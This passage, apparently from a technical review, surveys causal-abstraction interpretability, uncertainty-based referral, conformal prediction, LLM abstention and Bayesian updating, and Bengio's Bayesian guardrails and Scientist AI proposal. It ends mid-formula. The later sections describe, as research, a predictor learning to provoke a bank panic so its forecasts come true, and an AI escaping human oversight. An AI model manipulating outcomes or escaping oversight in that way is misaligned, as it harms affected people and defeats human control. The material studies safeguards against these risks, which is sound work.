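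The network's first layer has four units:

H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Later layers compute the size of the difference between H₁ + H₂ and H₃ + H₄, and zero means yes. H₁ and H₂ are equal exactly when the first pair matches, so together they should correspond to B₁. We can test this with a swap:

1. Run the network on 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is no.
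2. Run it on 1, 0, 0, 0 and record H₁ = 1 and H₂ = 0.
3. Return to the first input and replace H₁ and H₂ with the recorded values. The sums are now 1 and 1, so the network answers yes.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm, by setting B₁ to "different". Both pairs now count as different, so the algorithm also answers yes.

The two agree for all 256 combinations of inputs, so the algorithm passes the test for this variable. In larger networks, researchers try a sample of swaps and report the share that agree.

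Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own unit. One unit might hold u + v and another u − v, where u and v are the variables in the simple model. No single unit corresponds to u, but we can still change u alone by adding the same amount to both units. To find such variables, researchers apply a mapping that recombines the units, then perform the swap on the result. Earlier work by Geiger's group on a trained network found no set of individual units that matched the algorithm for this task, but did find the algorithm after a simple rotation of a layer's activations.

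### Any algorithm for almost any network

The test becomes too easy to pass if the mapping can be as complicated as we like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task. They assumed that no layer loses information about the input, that for each possible output every layer has some state that leads to it, that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers, and that the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.

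The result holds because a layer's state still identifies the input, so a complicated mapping can compute from it the value of any variable in the algorithm. After a swap, the mapping can work out the output the algorithm requires and pick a state that leads to it, so the network only has to pass the answer on.

Sutter and colleagues demonstrated the problem with sentences in which one person gives something to another and a language model has to name the recipient. They tried models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only the larger ones learned the task. Yet a flexible mapping produced perfect agreement with an algorithm for the task in models of every size before training, when the weights were still random. (After training, agreement was lower in the smallest models.) A network with random weights isn't following an algorithm for choosing recipients, so agreement under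 swaps isn't enough to show that a network follows one.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it. In another task, even flexible mappings matched one of the algorithms only about half the time, probably because they were still not flexible enough. More importantly, a mapping trained on sentences with some names failed on sentences with other names. This suggests testing whether the same mapping works on new inputs, a test that should be harder to pass with a random network.

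Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. In their view, a network can implement an algorithm in a minimal sense without the algorithm explaining its behavior well. A good explanation helps us predict what the network will do in cases we have not examined. If a child passes the matching test with shapes and faces because they compare the two relations, we should expect them to also pass with arrows that point up and down. A mapping tailored to the original inputs would give us no reason to expect this.

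This is a good reply, but it changes the test's purpose. On this view, agreement under interventions is only part of the evidence, and much of the explanatory value comes from predicting new cases. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with simple mappings helped predict a model's behavior on new versions of a task.

### Restricting the mapping

The more direct remedy is to allow only simple mappings. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear ones, which only rescale and add activations, if there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant information linearly. In their experiments, agreement under linear mappings rose with the language model's ability during training, as one would hope.

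Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a unit to a language model that correctly chooses between singular and plural verbs. The unit records whether the subject is male or female, but it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Its value, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Another value, n, controls the verb and is negative for singular and positive for plural. For both "the man" and "the woman", n is −0.5.

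We can also describe the same state by s = g + n and d = g − n, a legitimate linear change of variables. The man's sentence has s = −1.5 and d = −0.5, and the woman's has s = 0.5. If we put the woman's s into the man's sentence and leave d alone, the new value of n is (s − d)/2 = 0.5, and the verb becomes plural. The swap makes it look as if the subject's sex controls the verb's number, although the unit that records sex is connected to nothing.

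The same paper reports that this happens in real models. One published benchmark includes the hypothesis that a language model adds two-digit numbers using a variable for carrying the one. A linear mapping found directions in Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, that behaved like this variable under swaps. But removing those directions only lowered the model's accuracy at arithmetic from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so this does not prove that the directions were unused. The test is still useful, because losing a variable that the network relies on should usually make it less accurate.

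### Several explanations of one network

Even small networks can have many explanations that pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possibility. They found 85 parts that could each do the whole task alone, and on average about 536 ways to read each part as a combination of logic gates. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, both matched the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

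Larger networks had more explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) identifies part of the reason: agreement under interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is.

How much it matters whether an explanation is unique is debatable. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and few people see this as a serious problem. Méloux and colleagues mention this comparison and add that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know which of several algorithms the network is using.

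Some of the variety may also be superficial. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits, or working parts, from five language models that were copying sequences of words. Circuits found with rare words looked different from those found with common ones, but they worked almost equally well on each other's inputs, and researchers could swap their internal activations. The differences seem to have come mostly from the search method. The same tests can detect some real differences, since they found one in small networks that had learned two separate rules.

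*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports alternative circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Circuits that differ in structure may or may not differ in function, so one has to compare what they do in each case.

Studies of individual neurons have had similar results. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked small language models two-step questions, such as naming the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*. Replacing the activations of 12 selected neurons often changed the answer from Scar to Simba, the result of the first step. In 17 of the 28 cases where this kind of replacement worked, two groups with no neurons in common were each enough to change the answer. An explanation that named only one group would be correct but incomplete, and it would wrongly suggest that the group was necessary.

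Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how an intervention can be misread. Switching off 12 neurons weakened a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while switching off random neurons did almost nothing. Yet giving the 12 neurons the values they had during questions about other capitals made hardly any difference. They seem to have supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed whatever the question was, rather than knowledge about capitals.

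### Building the variables in

One could build a simple causal model into the system from the start instead of searching a trained network for one. A neural network would turn a scan into a few named variables, such as "fluid in the lung", and a Bayesian network would compute probabilities from them. In principle, this combines the neural network's ability to handle images with variables a doctor can understand.

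Two researchers tried two versions of this idea for a master's thesis. The hybrids were hard to train reliably and little more interpretable than an ordinary neural network. This is weak evidence, as one of the researchers acknowledged, because they tried only two designs and better ones probably exist.

Such hybrids might disappoint because their variables may not match their labels. If training rewards only correct diagnoses, a variable labeled "fluid in the lung" can come to carry any information that improves them, including marks left by a particular scanner. The graph would then show an arrow from fluid to disease, but the variable's value would mean something else. Labeling the fluid in the training scans would make this less likely, but it would mean more work for the radiologists.

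## Deferring, abstaining and gathering information

A system that can't explain its answers may still be safe enough to use if a person takes over the cases it would get wrong. Gillis and Trappenberg give this as the motivation for measuring uncertainty, because people may not question a wrong answer that comes with 95% confidence, but high uncertainty gives them a reason to step in. Much of this modest kind of safety doesn't require a posterior over weights.

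### When to refer a case

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 10, referring a case to a doctor has a loss of 1, and the doctor is always right. If the system's answer is wrong with probability p, the average loss from answering is 10p, so the system should refer the case whenever p exceeds 0.1. In the cat example, the averaged probability of "cat" was 0.695. With the same losses, answering "cat" would have an average loss of 3.05, so referral is better. Model A alone gave an error probability of 0.01, so a system that used only that model would have answered.

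The same calculation works if some errors are worse than others. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability 0.05, and the loss is 50 for missing it and 5 for a false alarm. Then the expected loss is 2.5 for answering "healthy", 4.75 for "ill" and still 1 for referral, so referral is best. In 2024, Papamarkou and colleagues listed unequal losses among the reasons to prefer Bayesian methods, but acknowledged that non-Bayesian methods can handle them too.

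The rule needs only a calibrated probability for each case, which could come from 720 sampled networks or from one network with temperature scaling. If the stated probability of error is 5% and the true frequency is 20%, the system will keep cases with an average loss of 2 each, when referring them would have meant a loss of only 1. This is a practical danger because calibration tends to get worse under distribution shift.

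Calibration alone does not make referral useful. Suppose a network makes 96 errors in 1,000 cases and gives every case an error probability of 0.096. It is perfectly calibrated, but the rule refers nobody and the errors cost 960. Another network also makes 96 errors, but it correctly gives 800 cases an error probability of 0.02 and the other 200 a probability of 0.4. The rule refers those 200, and the total cost is 360, including the 16 errors among the other 800. Averaging over a posterior might help separate cases in this way, but only experiments can show whether it does.

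Doctors also make mistakes. If the doctor would err with probability q, referral has an expected loss of 1 + 10q and is worthwhile only if p exceeds q by more than 0.1. A scan too blurred for the network may also be too blurred for the doctor. Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty could help identify such scans, since a doctor is more likely to make up for a gap in the network's training than for noise in the scan. Records of which scans doctors misread would be a more direct way to estimate q.

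### What another observation is worth

A system can also look for more evidence before it decides. The value of information is the expected cost of the best decision now, minus the expected cost of the best decision after seeing the new observation z:

value = min E[cost] − E[ min E[cost | z] ]

Each minimum is over the available decisions, and the outer average on the right is over the possible outcomes of z. The observation is worth making if its value exceeds the loss incurred in obtaining it.

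Suppose the animal in a photograph is a cat with probability 0.7, the costs are the same as before, and we can refer the photograph to a person who is never wrong. The best decision now is to refer it, at a cost of 1. A second photograph from another angle would cost 0.2. In that photograph, the animal would look like a cat with probability 0.9 if it is one and 0.1 if it is not.

- With probability 0.66 the second photograph looks like a cat. The probability of "cat" rises to 0.95, and answering costs 0.45 on average.
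- With probability 0.34 it does not. The probability of "cat" falls to 0.21, answering "not a cat" would cost 2.06, and referral is still the best choice at 1.

The expected cost is now 0.64, so the second photograph is worth 0.36 and the system should take it. If the photograph were less reliable, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, referral would be the best choice whatever the photograph showed. The photograph would then be worth nothing, even though it would still change the probability of "cat".

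To calculate the value of information, the system needs the probability of each possible observation under each hypothesis as well as its confidence of 0.7, and it has to use these to update its belief. This requires Bayesian inference, but over two hypotheses about an animal rather than millions of weights. Unlike the value of information, BALD measures information about the weights whether or not that information could affect a decision.

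### Referring eye scans to doctors

The most thorough test of referral with Bayesian networks concerns diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on 35,126 scans from the United States to detect sight-threatening cases. They referred the test scans with the highest total uncertainty and measured accuracy on the rest. They then repeated the test on 2,929 noisier scans taken with different equipment in India.

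| Method | US scans, no referral | US scans, half referred | Indian scans, no referral | Indian scans, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| Dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Variational inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| Deep ensemble of three | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% |
| Three dropout networks | 91.6% | 97.8% | 87.6% | 88.0% |
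| Three variational networks | 87.8% | 95.4% | 87.0% | 93.7% |

On the US scans, referral raised accuracy for every method in the table, and dropout did best. On the Indian scans, referring half the patients raised the dropout networks' accuracy by only about one point. Random referral would leave accuracy unchanged on average.

With the costs of 10 and 1 and infallible doctors, the average cost per US patient with a single dropout network is 0.91 without referral and 0.63 with half the patients referred. For Indian patients, the average cost with half referred is 1.10, which is higher than if everybody were sent to a doctor. Using three variational networks reduces it to 0.82, so the system is still worth using.

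Band and colleagues conclude that most methods fail on the Indian scans. They base this largely on a ranking score, the chance that a random sight-threatening scan gets a higher predicted probability than a random scan that is not sight-threatening. For dropout, the score fell from 94% on all Indian scans to 65% on the 30% that remained after the rest were referred to doctors. For variational inference, it rose from 91% to 93%. Their conclusion seems right for dropout and the ordinary network but too harsh for the deep ensemble, whose accuracy improved by about five points when half the scans went to doctors.

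Neither the usual checks nor calibration error would have revealed the problem. Without referral, the ranking scores were higher in India than in the United States, and nearly every method met the British health service's standard for detecting the disease. Calibration error on the Indian scans was 0.13 for both the ordinary network and variational inference, yet referring half the scans raised accuracy by 1.4 points for the ordinary network and 8 points for variational inference. Referring a fixed share depends only on how the method ranks the cases, while the cost rule also requires accurate probabilities.

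In another test, Band and colleagues trained networks on scans with at most moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 severe cases, so every error was a missed patient. Dropout detected 86.4% of these cases without referral and 99.5% of those that remained when half were referred to doctors. The ordinary network improved from 74.4% to 93.2%. The deep ensemble improved less, from 74.5% to 89.8%, and variational inference reached 86.7% with half the cases referred.

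Someone who chose the best method on US scans would therefore have chosen well for severe disease but badly for the Indian scans. When Band and colleagues used a small sample of 733 labeled Indian scans to choose training settings, without training on them, both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates improved considerably. Both Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods can benefit from such a sample.

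### Coverage without a prior

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in 2005, guarantees how often a set of labels contains the right one. It needs no prior and works with any network. A simple version has four steps:

1. Set aside 99 labeled examples that the network was not trained on.
2. Give each a score of one minus the probability the network assigned to its correct label.
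3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.75.
4. For a new input, report every label whose probability is at least 0.25.

The guarantee assumes that the 99 old examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally probable. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so with a probability of at least 90% it is among the 90 lowest and the reported set contains the correct label. For the cat photograph, with probabilities of 0.695 and 0.305, the set contains both labels and the system can refer the case. The guarantee holds even if the network is bad, but the sets are then larger.

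The guarantee holds only on average over all cases. If 90% of patients are healthy, the sets could contain the right label for 94% of the healthy and only 54% of the ill, and overall coverage would still be 90%. The method also doesn't give the probability of error for a particular patient, which the referral rule needs.

Papamarkou and colleagues objected in 2024 that conformal prediction needs exchangeability, whereas a Bayesian model can represent how data depend on one another across time and space. The objection is correct. For example, scans from India are not exchangeable with scans from the United States, so a threshold set on US scans carries no guarantee in India. But the modeller has to build the dependence into the Bayesian model correctly, and the usual likelihood for a neural network treats labels as independent given the inputs and weights. For new kinds of input, the model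 also relies on its prior, and the results on Indian scans give little reason to trust that prior.

The 2024 paper also suggests combining the two approaches by using a posterior average as the network in the four steps above. The conformal step would still provide the guarantee, and a good posterior would make the sets smaller.

### How often language models guess

A language model can abstain by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests this with 6,000 factual questions in six domains. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions the model does not answer correctly. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

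A model can have a low rate and still know little. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly (79% at its highest setting), but its rate is not among the three lowest. A model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses on 4% of the rest gives few wrong answers, but it declines about 77% of the questions.

How often a model should guess depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a refusal. The firm's net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, with refusals counted as zero, so answering raises the expected score whenever the probability of error is below 0.5. In the hospital example, that threshold was 0.1.

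### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Gathering information is useful only if a system updates its beliefs sensibly. Language models can learn from examples in their prompt without changing their weights, and several theoretical papers have interpreted this as approximate Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested one consequence of this interpretation, the martingale property. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's prediction for the next observation must equal its prediction for any later one, averaged over what the observations in between might be.

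If a coin of unknown bias has landed heads 15 times in 50 tosses, a uniform prior on the bias gives a probability of 16/52, or about 0.31, that toss 51 will be heads. The probability is the same for toss 100 if nobody has seen the tosses in between. If a language model generates tosses 51 to 99 and its predictions for toss 100 then average 0.4, the generated tosses have changed its predictions as if they were real evidence. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial with results for 50 of 100 patients. If a company used such a model to fill in the remaining results, the predictions could depend on which patient it filled in first.

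They tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4 on artificial data and compared the results with those of a Bayesian model. After 50 coin-like observations, most models stayed within the expected range while generating 25 more, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also violated it on invented patient records written in words.

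Uncertainty should also shrink at a known rate as observations accumulate. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations.

Small deviations add up over long sequences. A 1% chance of leaving the pattern at each step becomes a 63% chance over 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short sequences and removed outliers, which makes the violations they still found more convincing. Their tests refute the general claim that learning from a prompt is Bayesian, but they used simple artificial data and models from 2023 or earlier, so they don't establish how current models behave.

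### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

A language model that updates its beliefs poorly might learn to do better from examples. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Sha and colleagues had models recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model chose one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. It had to infer the user's preferences for departure time, duration, stops and price. There were only 624 possible users, so the researchers could write a program, the Bayesian Assistant, that computed the exact posterior. In the final round, it chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 47% for human participants and 33% for guessing.

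Qiu and colleagues then trained three models in two ways. One set of examples always showed the user's actual choice. The other showed the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. These are the accuracies in the final round:

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
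| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training on the Bayesian model's guesses worked better than training on the correct answers. This is probably because a model has no information about what the user wants in the first round, so training on correct answers teaches it to respond as if it already knew. The advantage held on tasks outside the training data. On a hotel task, Gemma scored 66% after training on the Bayesian guesses and 53% after training on correct answers. On a shopping task with real products, the scores were 73% and 61%.

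With 500 human users, the models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses outperformed the Assistant itself, even though they only approximated its exact inference. The Assistant did worse because its likelihood assumed that people always choose in line with their preferences, and the participants did not always do so.

Good recommendations do not prove that the model holds Bayesian beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the trained Gemma models. The model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Assistant in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. Its uncertainty also followed the Assistant's more closely (a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30), which matters if the model is to decide when to ask for help. It still put more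 probability on its chosen flight than the Assistant did, so its confidence would need recalibration before being used for that decision.

Simple linear readouts of the model's middle layers could approximately recover the Assistant's beliefs. When Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted a different belief, the recommendations changed somewhat, but no single layer or position in the text accounted for the effect. Transplanting beliefs from the Bayesian-trained model into the other model improved its agreement with the Assistant but did not close the gap. The model seems to have learned beliefs that it partly uses, rather than only imitating the answers, but it does not seem to perform a full Bayesian calculation.

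### A Bayesian controller for models that are not Bayesian

In their May 2026 paper, Papamarkou and colleagues propose keeping the beliefs outside the language model. They consider agent systems, in which a controller decides which language model or tool to call next, when to stop and when to involve a person. They argue that this controller should make decisions consistent with Bayesian reasoning, while the language models "need not be explicitly Bayesian".

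This is a considerable change from a 2024 paper with the same first author, which presented Bayesian deep learning as a remedy for overconfident language models. Eight of the 25 researchers who wrote it also helped write the new paper, which argues that the controller would need its own beliefs even if Bayesian language models succeeded. Uncertainty about words is a poor guide to whether a task will succeed, because a model can be uncertain which word comes next and still be certain of the answer, or the reverse.

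Their main example is a system that writes a Python function. One agent writes the code, another finds similar examples, a third looks for unsafe code, and a fourth runs the tests. The controller keeps a probability r(y) for whether the code will pass all its tests (y = 1) or fail (y = 0). When agent i sends a message z, the controller updates it:

new r(y) ∝ old r(y) × p(z | y, i)^α

The middle factor is the probability that the agent would send such a message given that the code passes, or given that it fails. The designers estimate these probabilities from past tasks. The exponent α sets the weight given to the agent's messages. The controller calls another agent only if the value of the information exceeds the cost of the call.

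Suppose the code is as likely to pass as to fail, and a reviewing agent approves 90% of code that passes and 30% of code that fails. With α = 1, one approval triples the odds of passing, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.75. This calculation takes only a few multiplications. Because the tests eventually show whether the code passes, developers can also check whether the controller's probabilities are calibrated, which they can't do for a posterior over weights.

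Directing the agents with well-written prompts is common practice, and Papamarkou and colleagues concede that it often works and that there is little evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities limits it. They expect it to work less well as tasks get longer, stakes rise and trade-offs become harder to balance, which is plausible but still a prediction. They also consider reinforcement learning and worst-case planning, which can produce good decisions without an explicit belief. They argue that an explicit belief makes it easier to weigh the benefit of more evidence against the effort of gathering it, or to decide when to call an expert. That is a good argument where someone can specify the trade-offs, but they offer their examples as starting points for design, not as tested systems.

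The paper also acknowledges that the exact value of information takes too much computation to find when many future calls are possible, so a controller would have to either look only one step ahead or learn an approximation. The probabilities assigned to messages may be wrong too, particularly for free text or after conditions change. The Bayesian Assistant's results with human users show that a wrong likelihood can hurt performance even in a simple task.

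Correlated evidence is probably the most serious of the admitted problems. Suppose the controller asks the same reviewer five times and gets five approvals. If it treats them as independent, the odds rise by a factor of 3⁵ = 243, and the probability of passing reaches 0.996. If the later replies only repeat the first, the probability should stay at 0.75. With a threshold of 0.1 for the probability of error, the controller would release code that it should have sent to a programmer.

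Setting α to 1/5 for each reply corrects this case exactly, but it would waste most of the evidence from five independent reviewers. The paper suggests setting the weights from each agent's past accuracy. Past accuracy does not distinguish five copies of one opinion from five separate opinions of equal quality. Different agents may also share training data or run on the same model, so they can make the same errors even when they have separate names and instructions. Developers would have to measure how often the agents fail together, and the paper lists pooling such evidence as an open research problem.

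## Bounding the probability of harm with a posterior

Referring uncertain cases to a person can lower the average loss from mistakes, but it doesn't limit the probability that a particular action will cause serious harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) looks for such a limit to use in a guardrail, which would check each action an AI agent proposes and block it if the probability of harm could be too high.

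The true probability of harm depends on which theory of the world is correct, and nobody knows which one is. The question is whether a system can use its posterior over theories to calculate a number that the true probability is unlikely to exceed.

### Why the average is not enough

In this framework, a theory is a probability distribution over everything the system might observe. There may be infinitely many theories, as long as they can be numbered, and one of them generated the data. Bayes's theorem gives each theory a posterior probability. Harm is a yes-or-no variable, and each theory assigns a probability to harm given a situation and a proposed action.

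Suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

The posterior average is the sum of the products, 0.111. A guardrail that blocked actions with an average above 0.2 would allow this one, yet the risk is 0.9 if Theory 3 is true. Using the highest probability of harm under any theory would avoid that mistake, but if the list of theories is long, almost any action will be judged too risky under at least one of them. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for the most pessimistic theory that is still reasonably probable.

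### Independent data

The simpler result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also requires that the true theory have a prior above zero and that no two theories make identical predictions about the observations. The posterior probability of the true theory then approaches 1 as data accumulate. The guardrail selects the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound. After enough data, the bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

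The proof uses the fact that, eventually, no theory has a higher posterior than the true one. If the guardrail then picks a different theory, that theory's posterior is no higher than the true theory's, but its product of posterior and probability of harm is at least as large. Its probability of harm must therefore be at least as high.

In the table, Theory 3 has the largest product, so the bound is 0.9. However, the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough. Suppose Theory 3 is true but its posterior is still only 0.01, while the others have 0.65 and 0.34. Theory 2 then has the largest product, and the guardrail uses a bound of 0.05 when the true risk is 0.9.

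### Data that change as the agent acts

An agent's choices affect what it observes next, so its data are not independent draws, and the true hypothesis may never dominate the posterior. Bengio and colleagues therefore rely on the weaker fact that the posterior probability of the true hypothesis rarely falls very far.

Suppose a coin is fair, and we start with even odds between the true theory and one on which the coin lands heads 90% of the time. The posterior of the true theory falls from 0.5 to 0.36 after heads and rises to 0.83 after tails. One divided by that posterior goes from 2 to either 2.8 or 1.2, which average 2. In general, one divided by the posterior of the true theory never increases on average. A positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory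 never falls below δ times its prior.

The guardrail now needs a set of theories that is likely to include the truth. Order the theories from most to least probable, and keep a theory if

its posterior ≥ α × (the total posterior of that theory and all more probable ones)

where α is a cut-off between 0 and 1. The bound is the highest probability of harm given by any theory in this cautious set. Theory 1 always belongs to it. Theory 2 has 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 of the running total, and Theory 3 has 0.1/1 = 0.1. If α is 0.2, the set contains Theories 1 and 2 and the bound is 0.05. If α is 0.05, it contains all three and the bound is 0.9.

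By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cautious set always contains the truth, so the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound. If the truth has a prior of 0.1 and we accept a failure probability δ of 0.05, α must be below 0.005. Both 0.2 and 0.05 are too large. With a cut-off below 0.005, a theory with a posterior of only 0.005 can block an action.

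Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no cautious set. The bound is the largest product in the table divided by δ times the prior probability of the truth. In this example it is 0.09/0.005 = 18, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The cautious set can handle some questions that data do not settle. If two causal graphs fit all observations equally well but only one implies that an action is dangerous, a cautious set that includes both will use the more pessimistic graph.

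### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit, a set of options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten arms had ten known features, either present or absent. A hidden list determined which features earned a point, so there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories about the list, all equally probable at the start. An arm's reward was its number of points plus random noise. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended.

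The agent favored arms with high expected rewards, which were also the most likely to explode. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

One guardrail was given the true theory, which would not be known in practice. It prevented nearly all deaths when it allowed only very small risks, but not when it allowed a risk of up to 0.1 per step. A risk of 0.1 at each of 25 steps gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93. A limit on the risk per action therefore gives little protection over a long series of actions unless the limit is very low.

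For the cautious set, the results depended strongly on α. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few deaths but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. Taking more risk increased the reward up to a point, after which early deaths lost more reward than the extra risk gained. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the opposite. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions do not hold here, was about as conservative as a low α.

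The theorem does not cover the intermediate values of α. Each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so α would have to be below about 0.001 for any guarantee and below 0.00005 for a 95% guarantee. In practice, the bound held more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for arms with a true risk of 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk, and its bound held often overall only because of the less dangerous arms.

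The experiment's conditions favored the method because the truth was on the list and the list was short enough for exact calculation. Even so, the experiment gave little evidence that a cautious set balances deaths and reward better than averaging does.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who led this work, has a larger proposal called Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two parts. A world model generates causal theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, such as how probable harm is if an agent takes a certain action. The system could therefore serve as a guardrail for other AI systems.

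This posterior is over theories written as statements, rather than over the weights of a neural network. A neural network generates the theories, but each of its weights has a single value. Many of the earlier difficulties with priors on weights therefore don't arise in the same form, and people can at least read the theories. The prior favors short theories, with a theory's prior probability halving for each extra bit needed to write it down.

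LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is trying to build the system. Its training data would separate claims from facts by recording who made a claim and when, leaving the system to infer whether the claim is true. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "the Sun revolves around the Earth", which is false, although it is true that Ptolemy wrote it.

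Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.2, and an independent source would make it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. If one such source makes it, the claim's probability rises to 0.43. If a thousand automated accounts then repeat the claim, and would have done so whether or not it was true, the probability should stay at 0.43. An ordinary language model trained on the same text, however, would become more likely to repeat the claim.

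Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also require the system to consider the truth of X as a possible explanation whenever a record states that somebody claimed X. They raise the objection that most data outside mathematics and science consist of claims, so the system might never learn what "X is true" means in other fields. They reply that one fact can explain what many people say in different languages and contexts, and that this explanation is more compact than a separate one for each statement.

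That reply is reasonable for claims about the weather, but a widespread myth can also be a compact explanation for why many people say the same thing. Bengio and colleagues call their assumption something to test rather than a proven result. They also specify what the claim-labeling process must achieve, but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

### Training that ignores consequences

A prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose a bank will fail with probability 0.05 if the system publishes a forecast below 0.5, and with probability 0.9 if it publishes a higher one, because depositors will panic. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.9 would both be accurate. If training rewarded the system for how accurate its forecasts turned out to be, the system would have no reason to prefer the harmless one. It might learn to cause a panic if that made other events easier to predict.

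The 2026 paper therefore requires training to ignore the effects of the system's predictions. The predictor learns from a fixed data set, and its only target is the posterior given those data. Later events may enter a future data set as ordinary records, but nobody may select a version of the predictor because its answers had good effects. Separate, inspectable code would choose between the two bank forecasts by an explicit rule, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm.

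The predictor still has to predict what would happen if an answer were published, because a guardrail depends on that prediction. During training, the predictor would answer questions about what would follow from each possible forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues say that how to ensure these answers are accurate remains an open problem.

The formal definition of this indifference uses symmetry. For example, a marker might move left or right along a line, with published forecasts influencing its direction. If the prior treats left and right alike, an indifferent predictor must treat mirror-image situations alike. It cannot steer the marker from both sides toward a point five steps right of center, because the mirror image of that behavior steers toward a point on the left. It could still steer the marker toward the center, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this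 gap. The protection also depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training could still produce a dangerous network by accident, even if its target is harmless. To address this, the 2026 paper fixes a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of that event by more than a chosen factor, compared with never answering. The paper then sorts predictors into narrow bands by training loss and proves that, at every step of training,

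P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

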